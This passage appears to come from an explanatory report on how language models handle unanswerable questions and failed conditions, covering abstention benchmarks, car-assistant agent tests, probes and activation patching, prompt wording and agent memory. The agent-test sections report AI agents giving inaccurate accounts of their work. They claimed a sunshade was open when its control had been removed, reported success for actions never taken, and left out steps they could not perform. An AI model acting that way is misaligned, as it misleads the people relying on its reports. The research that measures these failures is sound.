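Larger models did hardly any better. Llama 3.1 had a recall of 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Recall varied much more between data sets, from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to close to zero on medical questions from which the researchers had removed everything about the patient. Precision was close to 100% on most data sets, so these models seldom abstained when they should have answered.

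Reasoning training lowered recall by 28 percentage points for Qwen and 20 for Llama, while accuracy rose slightly. Recall also fell on math and science questions, which such training emphasizes. When s1.1 could reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its recall stayed the same or fell.

Part of this loss may come from how Kirichenko and colleagues ran the two models. They stopped the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and, for s1.1, added the phrase "Final Answer:", which does little to encourage a model to say that there is no answer. OpenAI's o1 is also a reasoning model, and its recall was only 3 points below GPT-4o's. Recall also fell only slightly when another developer added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to two versions of Llama, from 67% to 66% in the larger one and from 53% to 51% in the smaller one. The evidence is strong that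 some kinds of reasoning training reduce abstention, but 24 points is not a general estimate of how much.

Adding a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question) raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant loss of precision. The prompt told the models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to question false assumptions. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt can make up for poor reasoning about uncertainty.

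### Long reasoning about questions with no answer

Fan and colleagues compared questions that lacked a premise with the complete originals. In their main test, they removed one number from each of 582 grade-school math problems and checked that nobody could still solve them. The table shows how often five models abstained and how many tokens they wrote on average:

| Model | Abstained, number missing | Abstained, complete | Tokens, number missing | Tokens, complete |
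|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 0.5% | 202 | 212 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 54.5% | 0.5% | 103 | 156 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 0.3% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 1.4% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 0.2% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

The three reasoning models (the last three rows) wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, while the other two wrote slightly less. When asked for the value of *a* with no other information, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for several minutes and answered 2. But o1 abstained more often than any other model in the table, so long reasoning doesn't always prevent abstention.

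GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 abstained much less often when the gap was harder to notice. In another test, the researchers attached questions to the wrong stories, such as a story about Paco's cookies that ends by asking how many pencils "she" has. GPT-4o abstained on 96% of these and DeepSeek-R1 on 84%. On competition problems with one premise removed, the rates were 15% and 4%. These problems look complete until a reader does some of the math.

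DNR Bench includes 50 unanswerable questions, which Hashemi and colleagues gave to models with and without instructions on when to decline. They scored each model by the share of its responses that were correct and no longer than 1,000 tokens. The instructions raised GPT-4o's score from 42% to 98% and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in reasoning mode, from 12% to 82%. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 20%, and o3-mini from 0% to 2%.

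The low scores partly reflect the length limit. With the instructions and no length limit, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on average across the whole benchmark. These 50 questions also have no answerable counterparts. As with GPT-4.5 on the unsolvable puzzles, the gains from instructions may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

### People and reasoning models on the same kinds of question

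In September 2026, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues compared models with people in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. The researchers recruited 126 participants online and analyzed the responses of the 83 who passed an attention check. There were 24 math and common-sense questions, half of them unanswerable, and each person saw six. Participants first chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", then typed either the answer or what was missing.

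People recognized unanswerable questions well above chance, though on math questions they were better at recognizing the answerable ones. They spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and if anything slightly less on the unanswerable math questions. One explanation is that people search for a solution and stop when they find that something is missing.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then gave seven reasoning models 500 test questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, a collection of math problems with one variable removed. In the prompt, they warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain and stop reasoning as soon as possible if it was. All seven abstained less reliably than people did. The models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and probably more, though the evidence for a difference was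 weak. Versions of the same models without reasoning training were better at abstaining than at answering.

The researchers also had another model mark each sentence that mentioned missing information. At most about 25% of the reasoning came before the gap was identified. Some of the rest may have been useful, since a careful solver might check whether the missing number follows from something else, but much of it probably wasn't. (Tsvilodub and colleagues went on to train models with a reward that discourages reasoning past that point.)

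The comparison favors people in several ways. A third of the participants were excluded, and they may have been the least careful ones. The rest chose between two buttons, one of which was "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to write a response and decline without being offered that option. The models were also fairly small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. These differences affect the result on response times less, because it compares each group with itself.

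### Agents with missing tools

An *agent* is a model that can take actions by calling software tools. It can fail by acting when a necessary tool is missing, which may do more harm than a wrong answer to a math problem. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests this with a simulated car assistant. The agent has 58 tools, for example to open windows or plan a route, and must follow 19 policies. Another model plays the driver.

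In some tasks, the researchers removed a tool, one of its settings or the information it returns, so that the agent could not do what the driver wanted. To succeed, the agent had to say so. The researchers told the model playing the driver what they had removed, and that model judged whether the agent had acknowledged the limitation or made something up.

In one task from Kirmayr and colleagues, the driver wants the sunroof half open. A policy allows this only if the sunshade is already open or opens at the same time, but the researchers had removed the sunshade control. In one example, the agent opened the sunroof anyway and told the driver that the sunshade was fully open too.

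Each agent attempted every task three times. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which it succeeded:

| Model | Ordinary tasks, all three attempts | Something missing, all three | Something missing, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 48% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 31% | 45% |

Of the three models, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most reliable on ordinary tasks, but it was less reliable than GPT-5 when something was missing. All three sometimes admitted a limitation in one attempt and not in another, so a single attempt would be a poor measure of an agent's reliability. The simulated driver also made mistakes. In a separate check with five attempts per task, these mistakes alone lowered GPT-5's score on the tasks with something missing by about 9 points.

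Kirmayr and colleagues examined failures by two of the models. In about 40% of its failures, GPT-4.1 reported success for an action it had not taken, as in the sunroof example. In about 70% of its failures, GPT-5 did most of what the driver asked but did not mention that it had been unable to carry out a required step, such as checking the weather.

Newer models have improved, but not on everything. In *TRACE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a slightly larger version of the test in August 2026. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three attempts on 73.5% of the tasks with something missing. It did so on only 39.3% of the tasks with an ambiguous request, where the agent had to look up the driver's preferences or ask. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all three attempts on half of 30 new tasks of all kinds.

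GPT-5.5 still made the less obvious kind of error. In one task, a driver whose windows were fogging up asked for the front defroster. A policy required the agent to raise the fan to level 2, but the researchers had removed the fan control. GPT-5.5 turned on the defroster and the air conditioning and told the driver that both were on, but did not mention that the fan was still off.

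## Noticing that a condition fails and acting on it

When GPT-5.5 turned on the defroster without mentioning the fan, it may have overlooked the policy about the fan, or it may have noticed that it couldn't follow the policy and carried on anyway. The driver gets the same misleading report in both cases, but fixing one problem may not fix the other.

### Where an exception can get lost

Suppose a prompt says that a company's new owner will cover its losses, and a model still forecasts spending of 90 million from its revenue. The error could have arisen at any of four steps:

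| Step | What it involves here | Evidence that the step failed |
|---|---|---|
| Having the knowledge | Knowing that such a company can spend more than it earns | The model gets this wrong even when someone asks about it directly |
| Retrieving it | Connecting that knowledge with the news of the takeover | The model knows the fact, but its forecast changes only after a reminder |
| Judging the condition | Concluding that revenue does not limit this company | The model has the fact in front of it and still says that the rule applies |
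| Acting on the judgement | Forecasting from the owner's budget | The model says that the rule does not apply, then forecasts 90 million |

Such evidence is seldom clean. A reminder, for example, supplies a fact but also hints that the fact matters.

One way to look for missing knowledge is to ask a model to check a question instead of answering it. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected faulty science questions from about 100 students. In one, a deck contains 543 club cards, and Jake takes 561 of them and returns 111. Asked how many are in the deck, GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 = 93. Asked whether the question had a problem, it pointed out that Jake held more cards than there were. The table shows how often four models recognized the fault in 1,000 such questions:

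| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer or say what prevents it | Asked if there is a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |

The models evidently knew enough to find many of the faults they failed to point out when answering. But every question was faulty, so a model that always suspects a problem would score very well in the last column. The models are also old.

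### SaliTrap's impossible plans

SaliTrap, a test that Wu and colleagues published in July 2026, targets the same kind of error as the car-wash question. It consists of 1,145 requests for help with plans that cannot work, in four categories:

| Trap | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 195 | Carrying sand in an open funnel |
| Environmental mismatch | 164 | Navigating by compass in a very strong magnetic field |
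| Impossible timing or biology | 301 | Studying tomorrow to raise last week's exam score |
| Rule mismatch | 485 | Paying at a supermarket with arcade tokens |

The requests contain about six numbers on average, which makes calculation seem appropriate. The request about carrying sand in a funnel gives the distance, load, walking speed and price per trip, and asks how many trips are needed. A correct response explains that the sand would run out of the funnel.

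Of the twelve models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, declining with a sound explanation 54.8% of the time. Eight of the models did so less than 30% of the time. For each failed response, another model judged whether the tested model had noticed the problem early and complied anyway, noticed it only after working on the numbers, or never noticed it.

Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognizing a trap. However, they calculated this as

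noticed early and complied / (noticed early and complied + noticed late),

which leaves out every response that noticed the trap and declined. The published rates allow a fairer calculation, with all responses that noticed the trap in the denominator:

| Model | Declined | Noticed early, complied | Noticed late | Complied, as share of all that noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 11.9% | 17% |
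| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 10.1% | 28% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 7.0% | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 12.0% | 53% |

GLM-5.1 noticed the trap in 78% of its responses and Claude Opus 4.7 in 80%, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from what they did after noticing it. MiniMax-M2.7 noticed the trap in only 45% of its responses, so it had trouble both noticing it and acting on it.

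The judge could count a response as compliance even though it tells the user the fact they most need. For example, a response might warn that the supermarket won't accept arcade tokens, then work out the bill in case it does.

To test whether models had the relevant knowledge, Wu and colleagues went back to cases where four models had noticed the trap early but complied anyway, and asked again. When they dropped the plan and asked only whether the underlying claim was realistic, 90% to 97% of the new responses were correct. When they kept the plan and added a hint that it might be impossible, 60% were correct for Claude Opus 4.6 and 90% to 99% for the other three models. Wu and colleagues conclude that the framing of the task suppresses knowledge the models have. But the original responses had already mentioned the problem, so the models were likely to know about it. The researchers did not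 ask again about the traps that models had never noticed, which they might not have known about.

They also tried adding instructions to the prompt. Telling GLM-5.1 to first check whether the plan was possible raised the share of traps it avoided from 26% to 57%. A stricter instruction, to write a verdict on the plan before doing anything else, raised it only to 44%. With that instruction, just 0.2% of responses carried out the plan without objecting, so most of the other failures presumably included an objection that did not change the outcome.

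SaliTrap cannot measure how common these failures are in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept questions that models had failed and rewrote those that were too easy. They selected the questions using four of the 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which may have lowered those models' scores relative to the others. Every question also contains a trap, so SaliTrap rewards caution, as one-sided car-wash tests do, and cannot measure selectivity. Some of the gains from the added instructions may therefore come from greater caution in general.

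### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A study of questions with missing information separates noticing from acting more cleanly. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, had a judge model read the reasoning of two open models and record whether it mentioned the gap. They then checked whether the final answer abstained. They also tested an instruction to verify first that all the necessary information was there. Their results imply the following breakdown:

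| Model | Did not notice | Noticed but answered | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| The same, with the instruction | 43.5% | 3.8% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| The same, with the instruction | 27.2% | 7.0% | 65.8% |

Without the instruction, both models failed more often by not noticing the gap than by ignoring it. Even if they had acted on every gap they noticed, they would have abstained on only about half of the questions. The instruction helped them notice gaps, but it helped much more with acting on the gaps they noticed. It also lowered accuracy on complete questions by about 3 percentage points.

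The judge may have counted too much as noticing, so some apparent failures to act may be errors of judgement. For example, a model might raise the possibility that a number is missing, wrongly conclude that it isn't, and go on to answer.

### Reading a model's hidden states

Written reasoning may leave out things that influence a model's answer, so researchers also look inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called a *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small classifier that tries to read some fact from those numbers, such as whether a question has an answer. The usual kind calculates

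p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h is a weighted sum. If w·h + b is 0, the probe gives a probability of 50%, and if it is 2, the probability is 88%. Researchers choose w and b to fit examples with known labels, then test the probe on new ones. The language model itself doesn't change.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, used probes on five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models 1,000 unanswerable math problems and told them to say "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models did so on 18% to 52% of the problems. They gave an unsupported answer on 17% to 29%, often by inventing a missing detail, and were still reasoning at the 10,000-token limit on the rest.

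The researchers trained the probes on hidden states from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end most could tell the two kinds apart more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from the text the model has already written, because a probe can easily identify a problem as unanswerable just after the model has written "the problem doesn't define this operation".

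Liu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for an immediate answer. The models correctly abstained at least once on 53% to 85% of the problems where they had run out of tokens, and on 19% to 47% of those where they had given unsupported answers. But each interruption gave them another chance to abstain. At a typical interruption during these failed attempts, the models said "I don't know" only 6% to 37% of the time, compared with 70% to 87% during attempts that ended in a correct abstention.

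When asked to explain why a problem was unanswerable, the models gave a correct explanation for 81% to 99% of the problems they had failed. But the request itself revealed that the problem was unanswerable, so this result shows only that the models could find the flaw once they knew there was one. The evidence fits a weak or wavering judgement about whether a problem is answerable better than it fits the settled knowledge that the paper's title suggests.

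Their remedy uses the probe as an alarm. After each segment of reasoning, the probe estimates the probability that the problem is unanswerable. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system inserts a warning that information may be missing, tells the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, and ends the reasoning. On a separate set of problems, half of them answerable, the results were:

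| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems, before → after | Correct on answerable problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Much of the improvement came from the warning. When the system stopped R1-Distill-Llama-8B early without it, the model abstained on only 26.1% of the unanswerable problems and gave more unsupported answers than before. The probe was still useful for deciding when to send the warning. For all three models on which the researchers compared the two triggers, the probe worked better than sending the warning whenever an interrupted model said "I don't know".

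### Why a readable signal may go unused

A successful probe shows only that information is present in a model's hidden state. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. For example, a forecasting program might load a company's whole file into memory, including its ownership, but use only revenue in its formula. A probe on the program's memory could identify every company with a generous owner, yet changing the ownership entry would not change any forecast.

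A network can encode information without using it to produce its answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the parts of the hidden state that represent the objects, but those parts had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the corresponding parts affected the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them.

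In a medical triage test in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on a Qwen model separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model's own answers missed 79 of 144 hazards. One way of altering the hidden states corrected 19 of those misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had caught before, and another way corrected none.

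A signal can also affect a model's processing without deciding the answer. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave eight models questions from CLadder in which the stated evidence contradicts common sense, for example by implying that smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes recovered the evidence-supported answer at least 97% of the time, but the models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time. In one 7-billion-parameter model, Ding and Zhang identified a direction in the hidden states that seemed to carry the answer. Erasing it removed 96% of the difference between the model's outputs for a question and its reversed version, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. Yet pushing the hidden state along that direction did not reliably change the yes-or-no answers.

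Copying in the entire hidden state from a similar question that agreed with common sense corrected 57% of the model's errors, but that state contains much more than one signal. Accuracy also depended on the form of the question. The same model was right 26% of the time when it had to answer yes or no, and 99% of the time when it chose between two labelled arrows showing which variable causes the other. Ding and Zhang warn that their probes transferred poorly between differently worded questions, so they may have partly learned the wording.

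In some cases a single direction does control the output. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) gave two models passages paired with questions, some of which the passages didn't answer. At many places in the model, they subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. Of the resulting directions, they kept the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable" when added to the hidden state. Adding enough of it made the models abstain about 96% of the time, and removing it made them more likely to answer even when the passage lacked the information.

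This direction also worked better than an ordinary probe on new question datasets, where its recall of unanswerable questions fell by about 7%, compared with about 30% for the probe. But a direction that makes a model say "unanswerable" might represent the judgement that information is missing, or only the decision to say that word.

### Separating the judgement from the answer

In August 2026, Thavarasa and Sukumar designed an experiment that can separate a judgement from the answer it leads to (*Test, then Route*, 2026). Their prompts give a rule, such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. Some prompts swap the animals, so the correct answer for a number above 5 is "cat".

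The method is called *activation patching*. The researchers run the model on one prompt, save its hidden state at a single layer, and copy that state into a run on another prompt. Suppose the receiving prompt has the original rule and the number 8, so the model would normally answer "dog". The outcome then depends on what the copied layer carries:

| State copied from | Is the number above 5? | That prompt's answer | Outcome if the layer carries the judgement | Outcome if the layer carries the answer |
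|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, number 3 | No | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 8 | Yes | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 3 | No | dog | cat | dog |

Only the prompts with the swapped rule distinguish the two possibilities. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the outcome followed the judgement almost every time at layers 21 and 22, then followed the answer from layer 23 on. The model apparently made the comparison earlier, since changing the hidden state at the number had the most effect at layers 14 and 15.

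Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the test with three models and six languages. In 17 of the 18 model-language pairs, they found a layer that met their criterion for carrying the judgement separately from the answer. The other pair narrowly missed it.

They did not find a comparable general mechanism for turning the judgement into an answer. In each model, they learned a direction that switched "dog" and "cat" on new numbers, but it almost never switched "fox" and "owl". In Gemma-3-4B, the direction still worked when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, so it seems to depend on the answer words, not the language of the rule. Other search methods might find a more general mechanism.

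The setting is much simpler than an everyday exception. The prompt states the condition, so the model doesn't have to recall anything and only has to compare two numbers. The largest model has 12 billion parameters. All three models followed the rule at least 92% of the time, so the experiment shows how they handle a condition when they succeed. To find where a model misses an exception in the same way, researchers would have to copy hidden states between prompts on which it fails, such as one that mentions a takeover the model then ignores.

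## Writing a rule's conditions down in prompts and agent memory

Few people who use a language model can inspect its hidden states, but all of them can change the text it reads, so one option is to write each rule there with its conditions. The spending rule would become "spending is about 0.9 times revenue, if the company covers its own losses". A person or a model can check the condition before using the rule, and withdraw the rule if the condition fails.

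In the 1970s, AI researchers built programs called *truth maintenance systems* that recorded the reasons for each conclusion. When a reason turned out to be false, the programs automatically withdrew the conclusions that had no other support and kept the rest.

### Theorems that state their assumption

Computer scientists had to do the same in October 2026 with their own results on *3-SAT*, a standard hard problem about n variables that can each be true or false. A formula lists clauses, each naming three variables or their opposites, and a clause is satisfied if at least one of the three holds. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of values satisfies every clause. Trying all the assignments can take 2ⁿ attempts.

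In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. This is the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH). A strong version, SETH, is roughly that no algorithm does much better than trying every assignment when clauses can be longer.

Nobody had proved either hypothesis, so researchers who relied on them began their theorems with "if ETH is true" or "if SETH is true". *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives several examples. In one, we have n lists of zeros and ones and want to find two that never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about n² steps. If SETH is true and the lists are long enough, no algorithm can reduce this to, say, n^1.9.

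OpenAI then released a proof that ETH is false. The proof gives an algorithm that takes about 2 to the power of

constant × n × log log n / √(log n)

steps. For large enough n, this exponent is smaller than cn, however small c is. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too. Anyone could then find the theorems that had lost their support by looking for the two assumptions. Results that assume only that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm (P ≠ NP) kept theirs, because the new algorithm is still slower than any fixed power of n.

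Fortnow points out that the conclusions of the affected theorems may still be true. The theorem about lists shows that a fast way to compare them would give a fast algorithm for satisfiability. It does not show the reverse, so the new algorithm leaves open whether a fast way to compare lists exists.

The refutation also changes little in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. So when a condition fails, we should re-examine the rule, but we can't assume that its opposite is true.

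A mathematical proof guarantees that a theorem's stated assumptions are sufficient, but nobody can prove that the spending rule works for every company that covers its own losses.

### Prompts that ask for the conditions first

If nobody has written the conditions down, a prompt can ask the model to work them out before it answers. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* reports a test of six prompts on the car-wash question, each run 20 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never recommended driving when it had no instructions, or when the prompt only told it to act as an expert adviser.

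Another prompt also told the model to describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order. The model then recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials. It described the task in terms of the car in all 17, for example as getting the car to the car wash, and in terms of the person in the three failures.

Another prompt instead supplied facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, and only 6 of 20 answers were correct. The prompt stated the car's location, but nothing made the model account for where the car had to be.

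The four steps worked even better on a newer model. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the same short prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended driving in all 100 trials. Jo then put the four steps in a system prompt of more than 60 lines, used by the interview coaching tool InterviewMate. The model recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

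Jo attributes the failures to the order in which the model wrote its answer. The long prompt also contained style rules such as "Lead with specifics", so the model gave its recommendation before going through the steps. One response began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly worked out that the car had to be at the car wash.

This explanation is plausible, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways. For example, it gave the model the role of a job candidate and set guidelines on length. Extended reasoning was also off in Jo's settings. A model that reasons before replying might work through the steps first, even if its reply has to open with the conclusion.

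Both studies tested only questions about washing the car, so their scores do not rule out that the prompt made the model recommend driving for every errand.

### The same kind of prompt on paired questions

Li and colleagues tested such prompts on CORE-100, their set of matched questions with and without a requirement. They put one of four instructions in front of each question:

- think step by step
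- list the conditions that must be true for the goal to be achieved
- break the goal down into the steps or resources it requires
- imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question were missing

The table shows how much each instruction changed selectivity:

| Model | Step by step | List conditions | Break down goal | Imagine it missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
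| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |

Li and colleagues had registered the first three instructions as their main test, which makes 12 comparisons. They analyzed the fourth separately because it hints at the contrast the test measures. Only one improvement in the main test, the 0.041 for DeepSeek R1, was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Six of the 12 changes were negative. Small benefits remain possible, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 when listing conditions ran from −0.04 to +0.10.

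Selectivity is p_A − p_R, so

change in selectivity = change in p_A − change in p_R.

A one-sided test measures only the first term on the right. When GPT-5.4 listed conditions, p_A rose by 0.4 percentage points and p_R by 4.9, so the instruction would have looked harmless in a one-sided test. When DeepSeek R1 imagined that the resource was missing, its rate of false exceptions rose from 12% to about 43%, while p_A hardly changed. The model answered many of the questions as if the requirement still applied.

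One-sided tests can also make a useless prompt look effective. Suppose a prompt makes a model more cautious about everything, so that p_A rises from 70% to 90% and p_R from 20% to 40%. The one-sided score improves by 20 points, but selectivity stays at 0.50.

A single score that combines both kinds of question can also hide a decline on one of them. Telling models to list conditions raised overall scores on HOB, Li and colleagues' larger and less closely matched set. GPT-5.4 answered 74.8% of the questions correctly in all ten attempts, up from 65.8% without the instruction, and Llama 4 Scout's share rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. But Llama 4 Scout fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on the questions with a requirement. Its overall score rose because it improved from 28.4% to 58.2% on the questions from which the researchers had removed the requirement.

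The mixing does not explain GPT-5.4's result, though. The model improved by more than 10 points on both kinds of question in HOB but became no more selective on CORE-100. The two tests differ in how closely the pairs match, in answer format and in scoring. Li and colleagues do not identify any one of these differences as the cause.

A general instruction leaves the model to do the hardest part, identifying the condition that matters. Stating the relevant fact had helped GPT-OSS-120B, but asking it to list conditions did not make it more selective. Gu and colleagues had more success telling models to check first for missing information, possibly because the condition was the same for every question and the models did not have to work out what to check.

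### Lessons that agents keep from past tasks

Some agents store lessons from earlier tasks and reuse them. These lessons are learned rules in written form, but they often omit the conditions under which they apply. *CounterMem* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) presents a memory system that stores each rule with its conditions.

Suppose a user asks a database agent for everyone aged at least 18, and the agent writes a query with the condition age > 18, which leaves out the 18-year-olds. The system then works as follows:

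1. It proposes up to four small edits to the failed query, such as age >= 18.
2. It runs each edit from a copy of the original state and scores the result between 0 and 1.
3. If an edit scores more than 0.05 above the original, the system can store it as a record. The record contains the situation, both versions of the query, the test results and the conditions for reuse. Here, the conditions are that the request includes the boundary value and that the column has a suitable type.
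4. On a later task, the system discards records whose conditions do not fit and offers up to three of the others to a trained selector, which chooses one or none.

The test in step 2 works only if the database contains someone aged exactly 18. Otherwise, both queries return the same people and the system learns nothing.

Pu and colleagues also created look-alike tasks, which resemble an earlier task but differ in the condition that the correction needs. For example, a user might ask for people strictly above 18, so that changing > to >= would introduce an error. They compared CounterMem with ReasoningBank, a system that extracts general strategies from past attempts:

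| Look-alike tasks | CounterMem | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| Agent received guidance from memory | 91.5% | 88.2% |
| Agent solved the task | 49.8% | 36.4% |
| Memory made the outcome worse | 11.8% | 27.6% |

The two systems differ in many ways, so this comparison does not show how much the stored conditions contributed. In a second, more direct experiment, Pu and colleagues deleted only the conditions from CounterMem's records, and the rate of harmful use rose from 11.8% to 34.2%.

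In another test, agents received valid records at the wrong moment because the records had been shuffled among decisions. About four in five of the resulting changes to the agents' actions were harmful, compared with one in ten when the records matched the decision. Matched records raised one agent's average score by 18.5 points, whereas shuffled records lowered it by 1.1.

The size of these gains is uncertain because the scores seem noisy. In the main comparison, letting agents generate extra candidate answers without any memory lowered 9 of 16 scores, which is hard to explain without noise. Noise is less likely to explain the effect of deleting the conditions, because that effect is large.

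### How memory misleads coding agents

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing memory systems on the histories of real software projects. A coding agent first worked through earlier tasks from a project while the memory system recorded lessons. The researchers then froze the memory and had the agent attempt a new task from the same project three times. They used 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory and 50 that it usually solved.

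On the 133 harder tasks, the agent's success rate was 35.3% without memory and at most 42.6% with it. On the 50 easier ones, it was 94.0% without memory. The five systems averaged 94.9% when the history contained only related tasks and 93.5% when it also included unrelated ones. With so few tasks, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues read the agent's failed attempts with memory on 76 tasks that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. In 115 of these failed attempts, memory had visibly influenced the mistake. The researchers identified four kinds of failure, which can occur together. The last column of the table illustrates each kind with the lesson about age limits.

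| Failure | What the agent does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility mismatch | Uses a lesson whose assumptions do not fit the task | The column contains birth years instead of ages |
| Misapplied transfer | Applies an old solution to the wrong component or stage | It edits a filter that runs after the query |
| Scope expansion | Extends the solution further than the task requires | It changes every comparison in the file |
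| Failure to revise | Keeps following the lesson despite contrary evidence | It keeps >= after a test fails |

Misapplied transfer was the most common problem, and it often happened after the agent had found the right files. Compatibility mismatches were most frequent when the history contained only related tasks, so even a lesson from very similar work can depend on an assumption that no longer holds.

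Stored conditions would help most directly with compatibility mismatches. A record would also have to specify where its solution applies and how broadly to prevent the next two kinds of failure. In a failure to revise, the evidence against the lesson arrives after the agent has started using it, so even a complete record would not help if the agent ignores a failed test.

Memory systems usually store summaries, which may leave out the details that show when a solution works. Chen and colleagues therefore also gave the agent the full logs of its earlier work. The agent took about 34% fewer steps than it did without memory, apparently because the logs preserved details such as failed attempts and test results. But the logs did not prevent misuse. On the easier tasks, the rate at which they turned successes into failures rose from 0.7% to 4.2% when the history included unrelated work. With the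 longest histories, the agent had to process about five times as much text.

### When the stored conditions are incomplete

Even with their conditions attached, CounterMem's records did harm in 11.8% of the look-alike tasks. A written condition covers only the cases its author thought of, which is the qualification problem again.

Suppose an analyst adds "unless the state covers its losses" to the spending rule. Of 1,000 companies, 12 have their losses covered by the state and 8 by a private owner. A model that follows the note literally stops applying the rule to the 12 but wrongly keeps applying it to the 8. The note could make those 8 errors harder to notice, because the model has now checked those companies for an exception and found none.

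The analyst could instead write down the reason behind the exception: "applies only while revenue limits what the company can spend". This also covers private owners and arrangements nobody has invented yet, though it is harder to check. A model can look up whether the state owns a company, but it has to infer that "the new owner will cover losses" means revenue no longer limits spending. Writing down both the reason and the known exceptions gives the model something easy to check and a basis for judging new cases.

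Conditions can also become outdated. Pu and colleagues warn that a record may no longer be valid after the tools, database or requirements change. For example, if the age column starts to hold each person's age at registration, a request for everyone aged at least 18 still meets the stored conditions, but the stored correction no longer gives the right list. Pu and colleagues recommend keeping each record's source and scope, which would at least help someone find the records that a change affects.

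Developers can catch some gaps by testing a rule before they put it into use. A thorough test needs a case that complies with the rule, a case that violates it and a case to which it does not apply. For the lesson about age limits, these could be:

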